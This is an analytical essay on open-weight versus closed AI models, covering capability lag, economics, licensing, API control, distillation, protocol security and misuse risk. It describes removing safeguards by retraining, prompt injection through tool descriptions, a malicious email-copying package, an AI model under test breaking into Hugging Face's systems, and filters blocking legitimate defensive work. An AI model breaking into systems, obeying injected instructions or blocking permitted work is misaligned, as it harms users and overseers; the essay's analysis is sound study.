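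The lag is smallest when an open model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better one appears. Part of it can also be the developer's choice, as when Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for some days before publishing the weights. Raschka's figures for earlier releases don't show a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

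In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, the research institute Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open models were behind the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. To measure the lag in months, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

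The words "not significantly" in Epoch's rule shorten the measured lag because they exclude closed models that are only slightly ahead. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch's index when it came out in December 2025. OpenAI's o3, which had been available since April, scored 147.3. Comparing the scores directly, as Raschka does, gives a lag of at least seven and a half months. But each score has a margin of error of several points, so o3's 0.8-point lead doesn't count under Epoch's rule.

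How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the type of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla got 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open models are 4–7 months behind closed ones, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports.

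| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index, scores compared directly | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General index, allowing for error | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Chinese open models and closed models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
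| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. The UK institute sees open models catching up from a lag of 6–10 months for most of 2025, but Epoch's average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting out chips and closed developers have made distillation harder. It also reports an 18-point gap between the best closed and the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Mozilla had found open models only three points behind on that index in September, but some of the change is due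 to new tests in the index.

A short lag is also less useful to someone who can't run the model. The best open models need dozens of chips. In Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top on the same index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

Open models have sometimes led on a particular measure. Within hours of its launch in July 2026, Kimi K3 took first place on a popular coding leaderboard where users vote on the models' work. But whether open models make closed ones improve faster depends on what closed developers take from open work and how competition affects them.

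### What frontier developers have taken from open work

Closed developers have taken a lot from open work, but most of what we can trace came from papers and software, not from weights. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all chatbots, in a 2017 paper. OpenAI made PyTorch, an open-source toolkit, its standard in 2020. Both would have been just as useful to closed developers if nobody had published the weights of a large model.

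The development of YaRN did depend on open weights. This technique lets a model handle longer documents than those it was trained on, with little extra computation. Many models encode a token's position in a text by rotating pairs of numbers through angles that grow with the position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. In a text longer than any used in training, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. YaRN slows these pairs further to keep their angles in the familiar range, but leaves the fast pairs alone because the model needs them to tell neighbouring words apart. A short round of further training then adapts the model to the change.

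A few researchers outside the big companies developed YaRN in 2023 by modifying Llama 2, which they could do only because they had its weights. OpenAI used YaRN in gpt-oss two years later. Researchers at a small Chinese company published the rotation method in 2021, a volunteer group soon used it in an open-weight model called GPT-J, and Google used it in its closed model PaLM in 2022. But gpt-oss was never OpenAI's best model, and OpenAI has published almost nothing about the design of its flagship models since GPT-4. Outsiders can't tell how many such techniques the best closed models contain, or how much later their developers would have found them without help.

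DeepSeek's papers are the most discussed recent case. A model writing a long answer has to store data about all the text so far, which takes up a lot of expensive memory. In 2024 DeepSeek described a way to compress this data that cut the memory needed by 93% compared with its previous model. It also published a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers, that needs less computing power. The usual method trains a second large model to predict how well an answer will score. DeepSeek's method instead has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0 and two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right answers more likely, because they are 0.75 above the average, and the wrong ones slightly less likely, because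 they are 0.25 below it.

Moonshot adopted much of DeepSeek's design for Kimi K2, which shows that such papers help open developers catch up. It is less clear whether they helped the leading labs. In January 2025 Dario Amodei praised DeepSeek's handling of the memory problem as a real innovation, but didn't say that Anthropic would use it. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the ideas behind OpenAI's o1. If so, OpenAI learned little from DeepSeek's publication, although others learned a lot.

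Open weights could also speed up the frontier indirectly, by letting more people do research. Academics can alter an open model and rerun an experiment, and others can check the result. This helps less when everyone uses the same models. In 2025 a team led from the University of Washington found that training one of Alibaba's Qwen models with random rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other developers. Many papers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen, so some of their apparent advances may not carry over to other models. But the team could discover this only because it had the weights of several models to compare.

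The overall effect of open weights on frontier AI is largely unmeasured. In November 2025, Nagle and Yue wrote that nobody had yet quantified what open models contribute by spreading knowledge or by serving as a base for fine-tuning. They thought this contribution might exceed the savings they had estimated. A causal study would be hard to design, because a model's weights become available to everybody on the same day. The mouse study could compare mice that became easier to use with mice that didn't. A similar study of Llama would need a comparison group of researchers or start-ups unaffected by its release. Hugging Face's download counts and the number of papers that mention Llama can't isolate the effect, because both would have risen in an AI boom anyway.

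### Does cheap competition speed up the leaders?

Open models can put pressure on closed developers even if those developers learn nothing from them. In theory, this pressure could make the frontier advance faster or more slowly. Suppose training a new model costs $3 billion, and a developer earns $500 million a month from the best model available. If no rival ever catches up, a better model might raise the developer's earnings to $600 million a month. That is only $2.4 billion more over two years, so the developer has no reason to train it.

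Suppose open models catch up eight months after each release and wipe out the profit. The old model will soon earn nothing, while a new one would earn $500 million a month for eight months, or $4 billion, which is more than it costs to train. But if open models catch up after four months, the new model would earn only $2 billion, less than its training cost, and the developer would do better not to train it. Competition stops the developer from relying on the old model's profit, but it also shortens the time a new model has to earn back its cost.

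These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the other closed developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete with one another, so none of them could keep relying on revenue from an old model for long, even if every open model disappeared. The effect of open weights on the leaders is whatever pressure they add to that existing competition.

Open-weight models so far seem to put more pressure on prices at the cheap end of the market than at the expensive end. The average price per million tokens on OpenRouter fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026, according to Walker, but this reflects people switching to cheaper models as well as price cuts. Nagle and Yue found that prices within a family of models barely changed over their five months of data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol when it came out in September 2026,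 yet within two days it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models through Vercel, according to TechCentral.ie. A developer that can charge such prices for being ahead has a strong reason to stay ahead. This supports the view that cheap open models push the leaders forward, but rival closed models would have much the same effect.

There is no sign that open models have deterred investors. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion for AI infrastructure spending in 2025, the year DeepSeek-R1 came out. Spending might have been higher or lower without open models.

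Open developers have a harder time paying for the next model. Open-weight models accounted for about a quarter of the spending on OpenRouter, and much of that went to hosting companies that had not paid for the training. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability.

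### Developers that changed their release policy

This shortage of income is probably one reason open developers have tightened their terms. Epoch classed Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, as having unrestricted weights. Three months later, the licence for Kimi K3 required large hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and K3.1 Pro's licence kept this rule. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists a similar rule for MiniMax's M3. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.2 in June was permissive, but its licence for GLM-5.3 in August requires very large companies, with more than $10 billion, to go through a security review. Lambert notes that courts haven't tested most of these conditions, and that rules about displaying a model's name have rarely stuck.

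Meta went further when it withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta had been the best-known supporter of open weights, and this is the strongest example of a developer closing a model once it was near the frontier. But Meta has since partly reversed that decision. Lambert's October list includes a licence for Muse Spark Open, with conditions for hosting companies much like Moonshot's.

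Other developers have become more open. OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, under a permissive licence in August 2025. Google restricted the use of its early Gemma models but dropped those restrictions with Gemma 4 in 2026. Alibaba moved its open Qwen models to a uniformly permissive licence in 2025 but kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*.

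Companies that sell closed models tend to publish the weights of models that don't compete with their best. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5. The larger version of gpt-oss scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 scores 150.0. OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 141.6 six months earlier, so publishing gpt-oss spread an existing level of ability without advancing the frontier. The same is true of Gemma. Moonshot, however, publishes its strongest models, as Meta did in the Llama years. If more companies like these stop publishing their best models as they approach the frontier, open weights will keep spreading older abilities, but leading developers will learn less from them.

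### Bond yields around model releases

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, uses bond yields to study what investors expect from open models. If people expect to be much richer in future, they have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. The same should happen if they think a catastrophe has become more likely, because they may not live to spend their savings. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields fell around major AI releases, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open releases from late 2022 to 2025.

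He compared yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it. Around the median closed release, yields on long-term government bonds fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Around the median open release, they rose by about as much. When he pooled the two groups, the effect was close to zero. Corporate bonds followed a similar pattern. The models' performance and their distance from the frontier didn't explain the difference, and neither did whether the developer of an open model was Chinese.

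The rise in yields could mean that investors expect open models to bring faster growth, that they have a greater fear of disaster, or that they expect firms to borrow to buy chips and run open models themselves. Björkegren mentions all three possibilities and doesn't choose between them. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved similarly around open and closed releases, which is some evidence that people who follow the field don't think open releases speed up the frontier more than closed ones do.

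The result may not be due to AI. Other events that affect bonds may have tended to happen around one kind of release and not the other, which is difficult to check with 47 releases in under three years. Each release has a window of 31 trading days, so a typical day falls into about two windows. Björkegren's main method separates the overlapping effects by assuming that they add up. The difference between open and closed releases held up best in his tests, while the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend. His data also end before open models took over most of OpenRouter's traffic, and they leave out Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the strongest open developers of 2026.

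## Can access through an API replace open weights?

A developer can let outsiders build on a model through an API instead of publishing its weights. The developer can then still watch for misuse, fix faults for everybody at once and cut off abusers. An API works about as well as open weights for people who only want a model's answers, and it usually takes less effort. It works badly for people who need to change the model, keep their data private or count on having the same model next year. As website owners found long before AI companies did, the developer also can't take back anything that has already left through the API.

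### How a developer keeps control

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for this arrangement partly by showing what goes wrong when developers publish only part of a model. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Only people who found substitute code online could use the chatbot, and they had all of it. Shevlane concludes that withholding information rarely separates good uses from bad ones. A hosted service can do better, because the developer can make a decision about each customer and request.

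His main example was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI classed extracting keywords as generally safe, banned producing spam, and decided case by case whether customers could use the model to write social media posts. Customers never received the weights, so they couldn't retrain the model to get round these rules.

To enforce rules like these, the provider gives each customer a secret key that accompanies every request. The server counts the requests made with each key and refuses any above the customer's limit. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that Anthropic's customers qualify for higher limits by buying more credit and that the standard tiers stop at $200,000 a month. The provider can cut a customer off by disabling the key.

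Filtering is harder because it requires guessing what each request is for. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this makes the classifiers harder to trick.

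### What customers give up

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) noted that some providers already let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and many now do. Shevlane suggests that developers could go further by approving proposed modifications, or by running an outside researcher's analysis tools on the model and sending back the results. That would recover some of the benefits of openness, but researchers would have to ask first and could try only what the developer had thought to allow. An ordinary fine-tuning service doesn't offer changes like the one YaRN's inventors made to the way Llama 2 tracked the position of words.

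Customers also give up some privacy, because a provider can't watch for misuse without seeing how they use the model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. A hospital or law firm may be unable to accept it.

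Customers also can't be sure that the service will continue, even if they have a contract. Free web APIs have been around longer than AI services, and their record of staying available isn't encouraging.

### Facebook, Twitter and Reddit

From 2010, Facebook's API let outside apps ask users for access to their friends' information as well as their own. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, built a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Through them he collected data on up to 87 million people, and he passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The API was working as designed, although Facebook's rules forbade Kogan to pass on the data.

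Facebook used its control over the API, but too late. It announced in 2014 that it would stop giving apps friends' data, and existing apps lost access in 2015. When a newspaper reported Kogan's transfer that December, Facebook told the people involved to delete the data and accepted their word that they had. In 2018 journalists reported that copies survived. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty to settle the US regulator's privacy case the next year. (The effect on elections was probably smaller than the scandal suggested, since Britain's data regulator later found that the firm had mostly used ordinary methods.)

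Facebook and other platforms then restricted their APIs, and honest researchers lost access too. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) described a "post-API age" in which access depended increasingly on money and connections. As a partial remedy, it offered researchers a public copy of 651 million Reddit posts and 5.6 billion comments. In 2023, Reddit said that Pushshift, the service that produced the copy, had broken its API rules.

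Twitter also restricted access in 2023, under its new owner, Elon Musk. In January, popular outside apps such as Tweetbot stopped working without warning, and about a week later Twitter changed its rules to forbid apps that competed with its own. It then ended most free access to its API. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), researchers who had been able to gather millions of tweets a day for free now had to pay $100 a month for 10,000. At that rate, a study of five million tweets would cost $50,000. A survey of 167 researchers found that more than 100 projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. One of the tools affected was Botometer, which detects automated accounts and which Musk had cited when complaining about bots.

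Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) report in *RIP Twitter API* that the price of full commercial access to Twitter's API is $42,000 a month. They counted 33,306 studies based on Twitter data since 2006 and found that the number published grew by about 25% a year until 2022, stopped growing in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024. Some researchers may have lost interest in Twitter for other reasons. But studies often appear a year or two after data collection, so the early figures probably understate the loss.

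Reddit announced its own charges in April 2023. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit shouldn't give its data free to some of the world's largest companies (Fortune, 2023), by which he meant companies training AI models. The price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests also applied to developers of third-party Reddit apps. The developer of Apollo, which had about 900,000 daily users, calculated that he would owe some $20 million a year. That is only about $22 per daily user, and a few similar apps survived by charging subscriptions. But Apollo's developer had a month's notice of the price, and he closed the app.

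Thousands of Reddit forums shut temporarily in protest, and many people predicted that users would leave. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) followed 9,125 people who had posted in the forums of six outside apps. After the apps closed, the number of them active on Reddit on an average day fell by 22%, and about 45% of those who had publicly threatened to leave did so. People who post in an app's own forum are probably unusually attached to it, so the loss among all the apps' users may have been smaller. There was no visible effect on activity across Reddit as a whole, which weakens the case that fear of losing users will stop a platform from tightening its terms.

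Reddit will now end public API access altogether in March 2027, according to *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026). More than 14,000 apps and bots have registered to move to a platform that Reddit controls more closely. Reddit is paying $1,000 to each eligible app that completes the move, from a $1 million fund, enough for about one in fourteen of those registered.

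### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In all these cases the platform's owner chose to cut people off, but in June 2026 a government made that decision for the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had just released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for selected partners working on cyber defence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
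|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | The US government barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone |
| 26 June | The government let Mythos 5 return to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with cloud companies' services to follow |

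A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, the company switched off both models for all customers, while its other models kept working. Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though many of them can't have tried it in the three days it was available.

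The government was worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including one of Moonshot's Kimi models, could do everything shown in the report behind the order. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but it named the models it had tested, which makes the claim easier to check.

Supporters of API access can fairly say that the recall worked. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as the government feared, cutting everybody off within a day or so would have been extremely valuable, and nobody could have done it with published weights. Supporters of open weights can object that this speed left customers with no warning, and that foreign firms could do nothing about a decision made in Washington. The damage was probably limited because the model had launched only recently, and an order to withdraw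 one that businesses had used for a year would have hurt far more.

Fable 5 also came back with a new Anthropic classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted more harmless coding work. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Customers could not keep the original version.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that API access concentrates power in developers' hands. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for who gets access to what. He also argued that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives the public no say over how others use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes up the first idea by proposing that regulators, rather than developers, run different levels of access for learning, exploration and frontier work.

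The June order shows that giving governments this power doesn't by itself make access more predictable. The government's letter gave no specifics about its concern. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Informal pressure continued too, with Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reporting that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the possibility of another shutdown could create uncertainty around Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Customers deciding what to build on also have to consider that possibility.

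### Defenders whom the filters blocked

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, which the providers' filters blocked because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

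The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers. With AI doing the analysis, they finished in hours what usually takes days. Running the model themselves also meant they didn't have to send the stolen credentials mentioned in the records outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it.

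Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a strong incentive to tell this story. But it didn't claim that hosted models should drop their filters, and it shared its experience with the providers. Providers could approve security teams in advance and filter their requests less, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. That should help large organisations with time to apply. A small company that discovers a break-in may not have applied, and even an approved team would have to send its secrets to someone else's servers. But a small company may also lack the hardware to run a model like GLM-5.2 itself.

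### Copying a model through its API

The controls are meant to stop outsiders from reproducing a model as well as misusing it. Distillation gets around them because it needs only the model's answers, not its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

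| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic programmer could get through in a few weeks. A limit on each account therefore does little against someone who can open thousands of accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it says the developers went through resellers. One reseller, it says, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

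Monitoring worked better than banning. Anthropic looked for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skill, and says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Monitoring could not recover the answers already collected, which left Anthropic in much the same position as Facebook with Kogan's data.

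The evidence comes from the accuser, and the three companies had not responded when TechInformed reported the charges. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security. Even if all the numbers are right, they measure only how much data the developers collected, not how much the data improved their models. Small sets of good examples can matter a lot late in training, so DeepSeek's total could still have helped, though it looks tiny beside the trillions of tokens used to train a large model. DeepSeek had already taught smaller models to reason with about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model.

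Others object that distillation is ordinary practice, and Fortune (2026) asked where the offence ends and "industry standard practice begins". Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and says developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to competitors who copy without permission. AI companies are awkwardly placed to make that objection, since they trained their models on text from millions of people who never agreed to it. Reddit, which closed its free API largely for this reason, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly taking its users' posts without permission.

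False accounts and breaches of contract are wrong, whatever one thinks of distillation. Selling a model's answers to the public gives competitors some of what publishing its weights would give them, though more slowly and less completely. Anthropic warns that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

### Open protocols around closed models

Even if the model has to stay closed, perhaps everything around it can be open. The main attempt at this is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation.

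Suppose the weather company from the raincoat example wants AI assistants to use its forecasts. It sets up a server that follows the protocol. When an assistant connects, the server sends a list of tools, each with a name, a description in plain English and the information it needs, such as a postcode. A cyclist asks whether they will need a coat at five o'clock. The model reads the list and requests a forecast for the cyclist's postcode, the application fetches it from the weather company, and the model uses the figures to answer. As with the front and back ends of a compiler, each assistant and each service needs only one piece of software, so connecting six assistants to 50 services takes 56 pieces instead of 300.

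This keeps the market for tools open, because a new weather company can reach every assistant without negotiating with any of their developers. It also makes changing models easier, since the customer can keep the same connections. The customer still has to rewrite instructions and retest the results, because two models given the same tools will use them differently.

However, the protocol doesn't give anyone a right to use the model. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, a coding tool, at the time, and an Anthropic founder said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf already supported the protocol, but that didn't help it keep Claude. It looked for capacity from other companies that hosted Claude and steered users towards Google's models. O'Reilly is right that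 swappable parts keep a market open, but only while there is a good alternative to swap to. Rival closed models can be that alternative, but open-weight models are a more secure one because their developers can't all withdraw them or raise the price together.

The protocol also creates security problems. A model reads tool descriptions and results as text, and it can follow instructions hidden in them as if they came from its user. The danger grows as people connect more tools, because a malicious message that arrives through one may lead the model to misuse another. Some servers are themselves malicious. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that an unofficial package connecting AI agents to the email service Postmark had begun secretly copying every email to an outsider. The package's first 15 versions had been harmless.

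Facebook's mistake could easily happen again with AI assistants. Someone who connects an assistant to their inbox also gives it emails from people who had no say in the decision. The model's developer can filter what the model does with those emails, but it can't vet every server that receives them, because anyone can write one.

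## Do open weights make AI development more dangerous or less stable?

People worry about open weights mainly because a company that hosts a model can cut off an abuser's access, but not once the abuser has downloaded the weights. How much harm this causes depends on what abusers could have done without the weights and on whether everyone else has time to prepare. People also worry that open releases push the leading developers to spend less effort on safety.

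### What a release adds

Suppose 100 people a year commit some kind of fraud with the tools they already have, and a new open-weight model raises the number to 110. The marginal risk of the release is the extra 10, because the other 100 would have committed the fraud without it.

How much danger an open-weight release adds depends on what people could already use, which is hard to determine. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would push cyber ability beyond the existing frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A release that meets this standard adds no cyber ability beyond that of the best closed models. But closed models come with filters and monitoring. For a criminal whom these would stop, the release should be compared with the best older open model, and it might add a great deal. The filters don't stop everybody, though.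 Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that neither training a model to behave well nor testing it can guarantee safety, because nobody can test every possible request. The baseline is therefore somewhere between the best open model and the best closed one.

Small increases in risk can also add up, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. If each release raises a risk by 5% over its level after the previous release, the risk after 20 releases is 2.65 times what it was, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

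### How long safeguards last

Some safeguards, such as filters that check requests and answers, sit outside the model, and anyone who runs their own copy can leave them out. Others are trained into the model, which learns to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough retraining will defeat any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this take more work. In tests by outsiders, even the best of these defences lasted only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. A firm can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose.

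A sensible test of an open-weight model would therefore measure what it can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss before release and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high risk. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer published such a test before release.

Some open-weight models have few effective safeguards to remove. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network.

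### Documented misuse

The clearest harm so far comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Open weights clearly add some risk here, because a hosted service can refuse such requests and report the users who make them.

There is less evidence of harm from text models. People have published thousands of versions with the safeguards trained away, and researchers have found some tuned specifically for malicious work. This shows that there is demand for such models, though many people who download them may only want fewer refusals. It does not show how much damage the models have done.

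Attackers use AI for hacking. In late 2026, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Engadget's description would fit either an open or a closed model. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own models during testing, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent every incident.

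Comparing reported incidents involving open and closed models would probably make open models look safer than they are. Much of what the public knows about criminals' use of AI comes from companies reviewing their own customers' requests. Nobody has such records for a model running on a criminal's own machine.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If further training can remove a model's refusals, it may be better if the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the same kind of text, some with material related to biological weapons and others without it.

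The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. These documents made up about 8% of the total, and the strictest version discarded them all. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to restore harmless biology documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tried a version that never shows the model the choices side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

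The researchers then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models trained on filtered data resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. That is a big improvement, but the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Filtering should deter casual tampering, but a well-funded group could retrain the models for much longer.

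Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. An extra defence suppressed this, but no defence they tried withstood both retraining and a helpful passage. They point out that anyone who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model. That seems true for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires combining hundreds.

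The researchers also tried to mislead any later user by feeding models false documents about biological threats, but this failed and often raised the models' scores on the real questions. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as these models, and a larger model might work out some of the filtered-out knowledge from what remains. Results in practice are mixed, and Casper and colleagues cite a finding that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. They think filtering works better for a whole field of science than for general habits, such as rudeness, or for very narrow topics.

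Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much harder the method is to apply to hacking. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

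Without the measures, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points. The measures cut that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Percentage points understate differences near the top of a test, so the odds of success are a fairer comparison. The odds rose about 9-fold, but would have risen about 19-fold without the measures. By either comparison, the published model is much better at hacking than the one before it.

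This is probably because finding flaws in software takes the same skills as writing it. A model can hardly be an excellent programmer without understanding how programs go wrong, though it doesn't need to know how viruses pass between mammals. Somebody could also fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro on hacking examples, and because the model would still have the general skills, it might recover the lost points quickly. Filtering is therefore more promising against biological misuse than against hacking.

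### Narrow leads and safety work

Open weights might also make AI more dangerous by changing how developers behave towards one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A developer with a long lead can pause to fix a safety problem and stay ahead. But if it has published its code and science, its rivals will be close behind, and it may lose its lead by pausing. If a fix takes six months, for example, a developer with a year's lead will still be ahead afterwards, but one with a two-month lead won't.

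Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier modelled the idea mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its level of precautions. Teams also differ in enmity, e. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

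When teams can see one another's skill, the leader takes precautions equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more, the team behind would find it worthwhile to cut its precautions and overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%. If openness halves the lead to 0.3, the chance rises to 70%.

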